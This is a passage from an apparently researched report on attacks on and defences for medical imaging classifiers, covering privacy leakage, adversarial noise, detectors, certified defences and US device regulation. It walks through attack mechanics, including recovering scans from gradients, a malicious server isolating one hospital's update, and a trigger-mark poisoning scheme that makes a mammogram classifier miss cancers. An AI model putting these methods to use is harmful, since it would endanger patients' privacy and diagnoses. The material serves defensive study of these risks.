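where g is the hospital's gradient and ∇L(x) is the gradient that a candidate image would give. Many different images may fit almost equally well. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search by considering only pictures that an image generator can produce. This makes the results look more realistic, but it presumably also raises the risk that some details come from the generator and not from the patient.

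No search is necessary if the first layer of the network computes z = w·x + b and the update comes from a single image, x. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is the image multiplied by a number, s, and the gradient for b is s, so dividing the first by the second gives the image. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and s is −0.02, the update contains −0.012 for that pixel's weight and −0.02 for b, and −0.012/−0.02 = 0.6.

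When a batch contains many images, their contributions add up and the division gives only a blend. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a malicious server that adds two layers to the front of the model before sending it out. The server uses similar public images to prepare these layers so that it can separate the contributions. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on chest X-rays, brain MRI and a collection of small medical images. They report that it recovered hundreds of images at once within a few seconds, using a single round of training, and that the copies were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. Disease classifiers performed nearly as well on the recovered images as on the real ones.

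The attack also defeats secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of all the updates. To isolate one hospital's update, the server sends the other hospitals a version of the model that makes their updates zero. If three hospitals send 4, 7 and 2, the server normally learns only that they add up to 13. If it forces the first and last to zero, the sum is 7, which is the second hospital's update.

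This attack works only if the organisation running the project is the attacker or an intruder controls its server. Knolle and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study because they considered these assumptions unrealistic for careful deployments. Hospitals could also detect the attack by inspecting the model, which would contain two layers nobody had agreed on. Comparing hashes of the models they received would show that the server had sent them different ones.

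Attacks by a server that follows the rules are harder to detect but also less reliable. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that the published attacks were impractical when hospitals also updated the model's batch normalisation statistics, which are commonly used to rescale values inside the network. They devised an attack that worked in that setting. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that many demonstrations depend on simplified models or idealised training. It also cites the Swedish data protection authority, which concluded in one project that such attacks were difficult but could still let one participant reconstruct another's private data. Federated learning reduces the number of places that hold a patient's scan, but it offers no defence against membership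 inference on the finished model, which works the same way wherever the training took place.

### When a robust model leaks more

A defence against pixel noise can make membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences, including adversarial training, on pictures of faces, clothes and everyday objects. All six made membership inference easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, an attacker could correctly tell whether a picture was in the training set 57% of the time with an ordinary classifier and 76% of the time with an adversarially trained one, compared with 50% by guessing.

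Adversarial training makes a model's predictions more stable when someone adds noise to its training images, but that stability carries over only partly to new images. Song and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked new ones. An attacker can therefore add noise to an image and check whether the classifier remains confident. If it does, the image is more likely to have been in the training set.

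In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected that Song's team had relied on a misleading measure, because average accuracy barely reflects the risk to the most vulnerable images. They repeated the comparison with a stronger attack and counted how many training images it identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories instead of ten.

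| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: training images found | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: training images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 8.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.2% | 23.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |
| The same, with changes to the weights as well (AWP) | 82.6% | 10.6% | 54.4% | 39.9% |

The main finding held up under the better measure. Standard adversarial training doubled or nearly tripled the leakage. But the AWP model resisted pixel noise better than the model with standard adversarial training and leaked much less. On CIFAR-10, AWP leakage varied so much between models that it may not have differed from leakage under ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that more robustness doesn't have to mean less privacy, which seems right for a choice between robust models. A hospital deciding whether to replace an ordinary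 model with a robust one should still expect some extra leakage.

Robustness may also make it easier to extract images from a trained model. An attacker can start from noise and adjust it until the classifier gives a high score to a class such as "malignant mass". With an ordinary classifier the result is usually meaningless noise, because so many adversarial examples get a high score. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found that such attacks became feasible against a robust CIFAR-10 model, which responds less to meaningless patterns. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) similarly reports that recent defences against this kind of extraction work largely by making the model rely on fragile features, the same ones that pixel noise exploits.

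Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for medical images, where leakage could be larger or smaller. Medical training sets are often small, which encourages a model to memorise individual images. But both teams trained their CIFAR models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, nearly eight times the 0.004 that was enough to fool the CT, mammography and MRI classifiers, and training against smaller changes might cause less leakage. Until someone measures it, a programme considering adversarial training should weigh possible harm to privacy as well as missed cancers.

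### Limiting what a model can reveal

Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single record can have much influence on it. The usual method changes each training step:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for every image in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so an unusual image can't pull harder than the limit allows.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
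4. It updates the model with the noisy result.

The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set of possible outcomes, S, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which researchers also call ε. A smaller ε means more protection, while δ allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone's record was in the training set can become at most 73% sure when ε is 1, and at most 99.97% sure when ε is 8. Real attackers usually learn much less than these limits allow.

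*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that training on encrypted data gives no comparable guarantee, because the trained model's predictions still reveal what it has learned.

Knolle and colleagues trained models for mammograms and electrocardiograms with several levels of protection, and the attack became less successful as ε fell. But at ε = 1, some patients remained more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow, because it covered single records and many patients had several. For someone with k records, the bound weakens to kε. At ε = 1, the bound for a woman with 18 mammograms is therefore 18, which is practically worthless. Developers can apply the guarantee to all of a patient's images together, but this requires more noise.

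Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces diagnostic accuracy. Knolle and colleagues are optimistic and cite recent work in which strong privacy guarantees caused very little loss. A 2026 review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, warns that the noise makes models less useful and may do the most harm to underrepresented groups. Both can be true, because the loss depends on the amount of data and on how common a disease is. If 500 images in a batch show the same pattern, their gradients add up and stand out from the noise, but the noise can drown out the gradients from only two images of a rare tumour. A protected model therefore learns least from the patients who most need the protection, and a good overall AUC could hide this.

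Even a loss of half a percentage point in sensitivity, as in the earlier worked example, may be too much for a classifier trained on a general screening population, because knowing that someone was in the training data reveals little about them. The same loss is easier to justify for a model trained only on patients with a particular cancer, especially if anyone can download it. A developer could also limit who may query the model, which would not reduce its accuracy.

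Differential privacy may affect robustness too. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* argues that the noise can make a classifier easier to fool, though it studies tables of patient data rather than images. The July 2026 paper on fragile features cites work for and against this, including an analysis in which differentially private models were also robust. A developer who wants both privacy and robustness will have to test for each.

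### When unsafe data make an unsafe classifier

Data poisoning attacks a classifier by corrupting the patient data used to train it. An intruder who alters scans or labels in a hospital's archive this year could affect a classifier that a developer trains on them two years later, even after the hospital has shut the intruder out.

The hardest version to detect uses a trigger. Suppose a developer has 100,000 mammograms, 10,000 of which show cancer. An attacker puts a small mark in the corner of 200 of the cancer images and changes their labels to "benign". That is 0.2% of the training data. During training, the classifier sees 9,800 cancers with the right label and 200 with the wrong one. The mark is the easiest way to tell the two groups apart, so the classifier may learn to look for tumours and also to answer "benign" whenever the mark is present. (These figures are invented. The share an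 attacker would really need depends on the model, the mark and the other images.)

The developer then tests the classifier on 10,000 new mammograms. None has the mark, so the second rule never applies, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC are about the same as for a clean model. Testing on 10,000 images from the poisoned archive wouldn't reveal the attack either. About 20 of them would have the mark, but also the false label, so the test would count the classifier's wrong answers as correct. Later, anyone who can add the mark to a patient's scan can make the classifier miss her cancer without computing a gradient or knowing the model's weights.

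A radiologist would still see the tumour, as with pixel noise, and might notice the mark. But adversarial training against small changes wouldn't necessarily remove the rule, because a mark in the corner can change a few pixels by much more than the limit used in that training.

Storing a hash of each scan at capture would expose the marked images before training. It wouldn't protect the labels, which usually come from radiology reports or biopsy results in other systems. An attacker who changed only labels could use a feature the images already have. If she relabelled cancers from one model of scanner as benign, the classifier might learn to miss cancers on that machine. Staff could easily mistake the missed cancers for an effect of the ordinary differences between scanners.

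Measures that protect confidentiality can make poisoning harder to find. In federated learning, the developer never sees the images or labels, so she can't check them, and secure aggregation also prevents her from inspecting any one hospital's update. Differential privacy helps somewhat, because it limits how much each poisoned image can affect the model. But the guarantee weakens with each additional poisoned image, and with 200 of them and an ε of 1 it would be too weak to be useful.

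A hospital or vendor can keep a set of scans with biopsy-confirmed labels outside the archive and test every new version of the classifier on it. Testing would reveal general damage, and a fault tied to one type of scanner if the set includes enough cancers from each type. It wouldn't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the images.

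## Trials of defences for the classifier

Only a trial of a defence can measure the two numbers needed for the earlier calculation, which are the share of attacks the defence stops and the accuracy the classifier loses. The evidence on both is best for adversarial training. On medical images, it stops many pixel-noise attacks of the strength used in training, but the loss of accuracy ranges from nothing measurable to about 12 percentage points. Detectors and image-cleaning filters appear to reduce accuracy less, but researchers have mostly tested them against attackers who didn't know they were in use.

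### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after someone has made the worst allowed change to each image. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, write this as one problem inside another:

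min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The symbols are the same as in the PGD formula, with δ for the change to the image and E for the average over the training data. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights to limit the harm from that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so the software approximates the solution by running a short attack, usually PGD, on each batch of images before adjusting the weights.

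Noise used to train a model against attacks has to be updated as the model changes. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained their model on attacked images prepared in advance, and it became no more robust. Computing new noise against the current weights throughout training did help.

In a variation on the linear example, a classifier adds up two sources of evidence. A visible mass covers 400 pixels with weights of 0.05, and a faint texture covers 50,000 pixels with weights of 0.005. In one malignant mammogram, the mass adds 1.5 to the score and the texture adds 1.0, for a total of 2.5. With ε = 0.02, an attacker can reduce the mass's contribution by at most 0.02 × 400 × 0.05 = 0.4 and the texture's by at most 0.02 × 50,000 × 0.005 = 5.0. The score then falls to −2.9 and the classifier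 misses the cancer. A model that ignored the texture would give up 1.0 of the original score, but the attack could lower its score only from 1.5 to 1.1, so it would still flag the cancer.

A second woman might have a mass so faint that it contributes −0.2 to her score. The texture adds 1.0, so the ordinary model scores her at 0.8 and detects her cancer. The robust model scores her at −0.2 and misses it, even though no one has attacked the image.

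Real medical classifiers do seem to use this kind of fragile evidence. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) added noise to training images until a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the images to match. A pathologist would see ordinary images with random labels. A new classifier trained only on this set still identified the tissue type in clean, correctly labelled test images 59% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned this from patterns in the noise, so those patterns must also occur in unaltered images and correlate with tissue type. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore these patterns.

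### Gains and costs on medical images

The clearest gains on cancer images come from *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, which tested convolutional networks on slides of kidney and stomach cancer. Under the strongest of three PGD attacks, the AUC for telling kidney cancers apart was 0.429 with ordinary training and 0.932 with adversarial training. For stomach cancer, it rose from 0.000 to 0.595, which is only slightly better than chance.

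The next table shows how much adversarial training reduced performance on clean images in three studies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Images | Network | ε | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer slides | Convolutional | 0.0015 | AUC | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Kidney cancer slides | Transformer | 0.0015 | AUC | 0.958 | 0.938 |
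| Stomach cancer slides | Convolutional | 0.0015 | AUC | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Lung CT | Convolutional | 0.004 | Accuracy | 75.4% | about 77.6% |
| Mammograms | Convolutional | 0.004 | Accuracy | 76.4% | about 70.4% |
| Small tissue images | Convolutional | 0.016 | Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 76.1% |

Clean accuracy on CT and mammograms has to be inferred, because Joel and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models only on mixtures of clean and attacked images. In one test, a detector first removed the images it judged to be attacked. The detector made no mistakes on mammograms, so only clean images remained, and the trained model's 70.36% on them is its clean accuracy. The CT detector was right 99.2% of the time, so the CT figure is nearly as reliable. Each test set had well under a thousand lesions, so the apparent two-point gain on CT could easily be chance, though the six-point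 loss on mammograms is less likely to be.

If sensitivity fell by six points, a programme with 5,000 cancers a year would miss 300 more of them, compared with the 25 assumed in the earlier worked example. Even if the robust mammogram model resisted every attack, by the rule Ap = z it would make fewer errors overall only if attacks made up more than 8% of all examinations. That classifier was poor to begin with, and a commercial product might lose much less, but a developer would have to measure the loss before assuming so.

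The loss of accuracy on clean images also tends to rise with the perturbation budget ε. We would expect this from the linear example, because a larger ε makes more of the evidence unsafe to use. However, the studies differ in too many other ways for the table to establish this relationship.

Defences have been studied for longer on everyday images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and only two of the robust ones were more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, where every comparison used the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images at a budget of about 0.016. Bunzel also complains that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary version, so a reader who sees "84% accurate" can't tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by two points or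 ten. The medical studies in the table are better in this respect, though two of the figures had to be reconstructed.

### Whether more data removes the cost

Han and colleagues found that adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on small collections of lung CT slices and knee MRI scans. The loss was smaller on a set of 191,027 chest X-rays.

The team then removed most of the remaining gap in AUC with dual batch normalisation, which uses one set of batch normalisation settings for clean images and another for attacked ones, with all other weights shared. With this change, they found no significant difference in AUC from ordinary training on any of the three collections.

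The high accuracy on clean images seems to come from the batch normalisation settings for clean images, and the smoothest response to noise from the settings for attacked ones. Scans don't come labelled as clean or attacked, so a hospital would have to choose one set or find a way to pick between them for each scan. On kidney slides, dual batch normalisation protected the network no better than plain adversarial training.

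Robust models were less accurate and less stable than ordinary ones on pneumonia, an exception even among the chest X-rays. Only 2.4% of the images showed pneumonia, and Han and colleagues suggest that the models did worse because there were too few cases. This matters for cancer screening, where about 0.5% of examinations show cancer, although developers can collect extra cancer cases for training.

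Adversarial training may also help when nobody attacks. Mouton and colleagues tested their tissue classifiers on images degraded by blur, compression, changes of contrast and similar faults. Balanced accuracy on these images was 25% after ordinary training and 46% after adversarial training. For retinal scans, the figures were 28% and 61%. If a hospital's images vary in quality, this gain could offset some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on good ones. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the team didn't try the simpler remedy of adding blurred and compressed images to ordinary training. They also didn't test images from other hospitals. Han and colleagues tested their models on 22,433 X-rays from other hospitals, and their best robust model was slightly worse than the ordinary one for several conditions.

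Radiologists found adversarially trained models easier to interpret. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On lung CT, the maps averaged 0.47 for ordinary models and 2.32 for adversarially trained ones. A better map could help a radiologist notice when the classifier is wrong, though a score of 2.32 is well short of a clear guide. A programme would also have to weigh these benefits against the extra leakage of patient data that adversarial training may cause.

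### A CT phantom with no measurable loss

Balli and colleagues report robustness without a loss of performance. Their software imitates people judging how visible small objects are on CT, which helps hospitals choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images. It doesn't diagnose patients. The objects were plastic cylinders, 3 to 7 mm wide, inside a plastic block (a phantom). For each image, the software gave a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder was present, along with a location.

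The team attacked the software with full knowledge of its weights. One attack, Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the software's answer, without a fixed limit on its size. It changed the confidence score in 52% of images before adversarial training and 7% afterwards, or 13% when the training also covered attacks on the location. Training made no statistically significant difference to how well the software agreed with human observers.

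The 7% figure probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so it should succeed almost every time. Yet it succeeded only 52% of the time on the undefended software, while a cruder single-step attack reached 75%. After training, the single-step attack had almost no success at budgets up to 0.01, but it still succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1. Changes that defeated the trained software therefore existed for most images, but the Carlini-Wagner attack usually failed to find them. A person might well see the noise at 0.1. Still, the safest conclusion is that training protected the software well against small changes and poorly against larger ones.

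There are good reasons to doubt that adversarial training would also leave performance intact on images of patients. A plastic cylinder in a uniform block appears as a disc slightly brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the image contains little other evidence of it. In terms of the linear example, the task depends almost entirely on the mass, so a model loses little by ignoring the texture. The software also learned to match human judgements, which presumably rest on features that survive faint noise. A cancer classifier usually learns from biopsy results and can pick up real signs of disease that people overlook, but adversarial training may make it stop using those signs first.

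The team also had 30,000 images of one phantom from one scanner, far more than most collections offer for such a simple question. A non-significant result does not rule out a small difference. In the worked example, a difference of half a percentage point in sensitivity was enough to matter, and five rounds of cross-validation on a phantom would be unlikely to detect it.

### Training for the wrong attack

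A model trained to resist one kind of image change may have no protection against another. The pathology experiments included AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image, whereas PGD adds noise. AdvDrop succeeded against the ordinary convolutional network on 56% to 69% of image tiles, depending on the attack's strength, and against the adversarially trained one on 69% to 76%.

Larger changes of the same kind also fooled the adversarially trained classifier. The team trained it with a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.0015, but observers who looked for the noise on kidney slides didn't notice it until ε reached about 0.19 on average, so the training covered less than 1% of the range that people couldn't see. At ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded on 72% of tiles after adversarial training, slightly more than before it. The team tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, so the study doesn't show at what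 budget the protection failed.

Developers could train with a larger perturbation budget, but the classifier would probably lose more accuracy on clean images. Developers also have to choose the budget before they know what an attacker will do, and the attacker can exceed it.

### Detectors that reject suspicious images

A detector tries to recognise attacked images before they reach the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. Joel and colleagues trained five detectors on clean and attacked scans. At a perturbation budget of 0.004, the best detector correctly identified all of the CT scans and mammograms, and 90.0% of the brain MRI scans, as clean or PGD-attacked. The weakest correctly identified 67.1% of the mammograms. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect but also harmed the classifier's performance less.

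They then compared this detector, adversarial training, and the two combined on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

All three undefended classifiers scored almost exactly 50%, although one was far more accurate than the others on clean images. The most likely explanation is that the noise reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. If so, it reversed almost all of the mammogram classifier's correct answers, and the earlier estimate of 69% was too low because it assumed that the noise corrected no mistakes.

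The comparison also favours the detector because it leaves out the attacked scans that the detector rejects, whereas an adversarially trained model has to classify those scans and scores lower if it gets them wrong. In a clinic, a patient whose scan is rejected still needs a diagnosis, so the detector works as intended if a radiologist is available to read the scan instead.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska built a detector that needs no training. It compares the classifier's score for an image with its score after adding random noise, repeats this eight times and takes the median change. Noise should barely move the score of a clean image. If the score moves by more than

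θ = 2 × the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images

the software treats the image as attacked. The pair tested the method on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans with and without tumours, using three networks and four kinds of attack. On average it caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

Those averages leave out attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. In a test on one chest X-ray model that included failed attacks, as well as images the classifier had misread before any attack, the detector caught 86.1%. Failed attacks do no harm, so the lower figure is less of a problem than it seems.

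A greater worry is that the researchers' explanation for why the method works, that random noise disrupts the attacker's pattern, does not fit the linear example. There, adding random noise to an attacked image would move its score by only about 0.02 and leave the crafted shift of 5.0 in place. The detector can work only if an attacked image lies in a small region of wrong answers, so that random noise can move it back out. The researchers' multi-step attacks made this likely because they stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. An attacker who continued past that point might reach a region where noise is less likely to restore the correct answer.

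### False alarms when attacks are rare

About half of the images in these tests were attacked, and at that rate a detector that is wrong a few per cent of the time is very useful. The next table shows how a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity performs on one million scans as attacks become rarer.

| Share of scans attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
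|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 1 in 40,000 | about 25 | 10,000 | about 400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |

If one scan in 100,000 is attacked, more than 99.9% of alarms are false. The average rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report would produce about 3,200 false alarms for each attack caught.

Even a perfect laboratory score is weak evidence of how a detector would perform at rates this low. Joel and colleagues had about 565 mammogram lesions in their test set. By the same rule as for random audits, no false alarms in 565 clean images gives 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.5%, which would allow some 5,300 false alarms in a million scans. If one scan in 100,000 is attacked, a detector would need a specificity of 99.999% to raise no more false alarms than there are attacks.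 Showing that it had that specificity would take about 300,000 clean scans with no false alarms.

Whether 10,000 false alarms a year are too many depends on how staff must respond to each one. They couldn't trace the file's history every time, but if each flagged scan went to an extra human reader, the programme would need human readings for 1% more of its scans, which it might well accept. The extra reader would catch many of the masses hidden by noise, and nobody would have to prove that an attack had taken place.

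Many alarms together are also much more informative than one. A site that screens 24,000 women a year handles roughly 100 on a working day, so this detector would raise about one false alarm a day. If an intruder began altering every scan, the detector would raise about 100 a day, and staff would know by the afternoon that something was wrong. Detectors are therefore better at catching the large intrusions in the earlier example than at protecting one chosen patient, whose alarm would look the same as the usual false alarm.

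### Cleaning, randomising and combining

Software can try to remove the noise from a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. It might blur every scan slightly, or make several randomly altered copies and average the results. These methods need no retraining, so a hospital could in principle add them to a product it already has.

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested three defences. Their model segments, or outlines, a nodule and doesn't classify it as benign or malignant. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 760, the coefficient is 0.76, the model's average on clean images.

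One attack concentrated extra speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, around the edge of the nodule. The other disturbed patterns of medium fineness throughout the image. The attacker could query the model 500 times for each nodule but couldn't see its weights. The three defences were:

- a slight blur followed by a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its neighbourhood
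- five copies with random changes of size and blur, whose results the software averaged
- five copies with a wider range of random changes, combined with more weight on the parts where they agreed

| | Clean | Speckle attack | Medium-pattern attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random copies, averaged | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
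| Random copies, weighted by agreement | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The defences recovered between 28% and 36% of what the model had lost to the speckle attack. Their gains against the other attack were small, and none was statistically significant. The trial used only 31 test nodules, so it had very little chance of detecting gains of that size, and Dietrich and McShannon rightly call the result inconclusive.

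The paper describes the loss of performance on clean images as negligible, and it was negligible by the Dice coefficient. But the filter made the model draw larger outlines. On clean images, the share of the true nodule that the outline covered rose from 0.76 to 0.81, while the share of the outlined area that was nodule fell from 0.81 to 0.76. These changes cancelled out in the Dice coefficient. A measure of the distance between the predicted and true boundaries worsened from 33 pixels to 41, though it varied a great deal between nodules. The larger outlines also cast doubt on one apparent benefit of the filter. Under the medium-pattern attack, it raised coverage of the nodule by 0.07, but it raised coverage by 0.05 when there was no attack.

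Blurring could do far more harm in mammography. Borra and colleagues list microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium in the breast, among the subtle signs of early disease. If a speck appears as one pixel of 200 with eight neighbours at 100, a median filter changes it to 100, which removes the speck. A filter that leaves the outline of a thyroid nodule almost unchanged could therefore erase the only evidence of a cancer. The ultrasound trial can't show how often this would happen, because thyroid nodules are much larger than microcalcifications.

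The third defence is only a limited ensemble because all five copies went through the same network. Using several different networks might work better. Suppose noise fools each of three classifiers 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time. If the same images fool all three, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time, and the hospital gains no protection from paying for two extra classifiers. In the transfer experiments described earlier, one noise pattern damaged many different pathology models, which suggests that errors under attack are often far from independent.

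### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker looks for an image that gets past both the defence and the classifier. A trial without such attackers can make a weak defence look perfect. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails because it has no direction to follow. The classifier is still as fragile as before, and an attacker could compute the noise on a copy without the rounding. With ε = 0.02, about 30% of the pixels would cross into the next level, and each of those would move by more than three times the original change. In the linear example, the total effect on the score would be about the same as with no defence.

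Many published defences have failed in roughly this way, including some of the 18 that Gilmer and colleagues counted. Adversarial training is easier to test fairly because the whole defence is in the model's weights, so any white-box attack on the retrained model also attacks the defence. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is a stronger test than PGD alone.

| Trial | Defence | Did the attacks take account of the defence? |
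|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Adversarial training | Yes, with AutoAttack |
| *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* | Adversarial training | Yes, with several attacks including AutoAttack |
| Han and colleagues | Adversarial training | Yes, with PGD |
| Balli and colleagues | Adversarial training | Yes, but one of the two attacks was probably weak |
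| Joel and colleagues | Detectors | No |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Noise test | No |
| Dietrich and McShannon | Cleaning and random copies | No, as they state themselves |

Mouton and colleagues provide the best evidence of how well defences withstand a strong attack. AutoAttack reduced the balanced accuracy of their ordinary models to almost zero, while their adversarially trained models kept 57% to 74%. Joel and colleagues also tested adversarial training, but they seem to have tested every defence on the same attacked images, which were computed against the original model. If so, the adversarially trained models faced noise designed for a different network, and the results probably overstate their robustness.

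Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their noise test because it is hard to make an attack that withstands noise, but they didn't try to make one. The 2018 patch was optimised over random positions, sizes and rotations, and there is no obvious reason why an attacker couldn't optimise an attack over random noise in the same way.

A randomised defence protects less when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being stopped, someone who submits 20 versions of an image has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. A dishonest clinic might be able to make repeated attempts against an insurer's software. In breast screening, the hospital normally sends each mammogram to the classifier once, so an intruder would have to succeed the first time.

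### A guarantee that holds against any attack

Testing can never show that the next attacker won't be cleverer. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) makes this point about detectors and noise removal, which guarantee nothing when they miss a perturbation. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the result, repeats this many times with new noise and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the image shorter than

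R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal function. The length of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and altering the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the 1% of copies that are misclassified all lie on the side the attacker is moving towards, beyond a boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the cloud by 2.33 × 0.25, or 0.58, puts the boundary through its centre, so half the copies are misclassified. After any smaller move, most copies are still classified correctly. This holds however the attacker chose the change, so it covers adaptive attacks too.

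A radius of 0.58 is small for an image. A change of 0.02 in each of 50,176 pixels has length 0.02 × 224, or about 4.5, nearly eight times the guaranteed radius. If the change is spread evenly over all the pixels, the guarantee covers only 0.0026 in each, about two-thirds of one grey level out of 256. Even the budget of 0.004 per pixel that fooled the cancer classifiers has length 0.90, which exceeds the radius. Covering a length of 4.5 with the same probabilities would need noise with σ = 1.93, almost twice the range from black to white, which would leave very little of the mammogram visible.

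Beyond the radius, the smoothed classifier may still resist an attack, but there is no proof that it will. The proof also depends on p₁, which the software can only estimate from samples. If the classifier gives the same answer for 300 noisy copies of a scan, p₁ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, but this takes 300 classifications per scan instead of one. Dietrich and McShannon mention the extra computation and reduced accuracy as drawbacks of such guarantees. None of the trials above measured these drawbacks on cancer images.

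The guarantee also covers only whether the answer can change. If the classifier calls a real cancer benign in 99% of the noisy copies, the formula gives that wrong answer the same certified radius as a correct answer with 99% agreement.

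## What regulators ask of device makers

None of the defences in those trials is compulsory. American law requires makers of connected medical devices to show that their products are secure, but neither the law nor the FDA's final guidance on it mentions adversarial examples. The European Union's AI Act does mention them, but the relevant article won't apply to medical devices before August 2028.

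### What American law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to companies that ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". A cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts any device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant it to go online. A classifier that receives scans over a hospital network therefore meets this condition.

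The maker of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches, as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's software components.

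Failing to meet the second requirement is a prohibited act under the same law. None of the three requirements mentions altered images, poisoned training data or stolen models. But the FDA defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a system that someone could exploit, which seems to include a classifier's susceptibility to pixel noise. If the agency took that view, a maker might have to release a fix for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely.

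A hospital could learn from the software bill of materials that a product uses DCMTK, an imaging toolkit with several known flaws. The list might not show that the classifier is built on a public pathology model, which an attacker could use to help compute adversarial noise.

The law also applies only when a company seeks FDA authorisation, so a classifier authorised before March 2023 can stay on sale without meeting these requirements until its maker needs authorisation for a change.

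### What the FDA recommends

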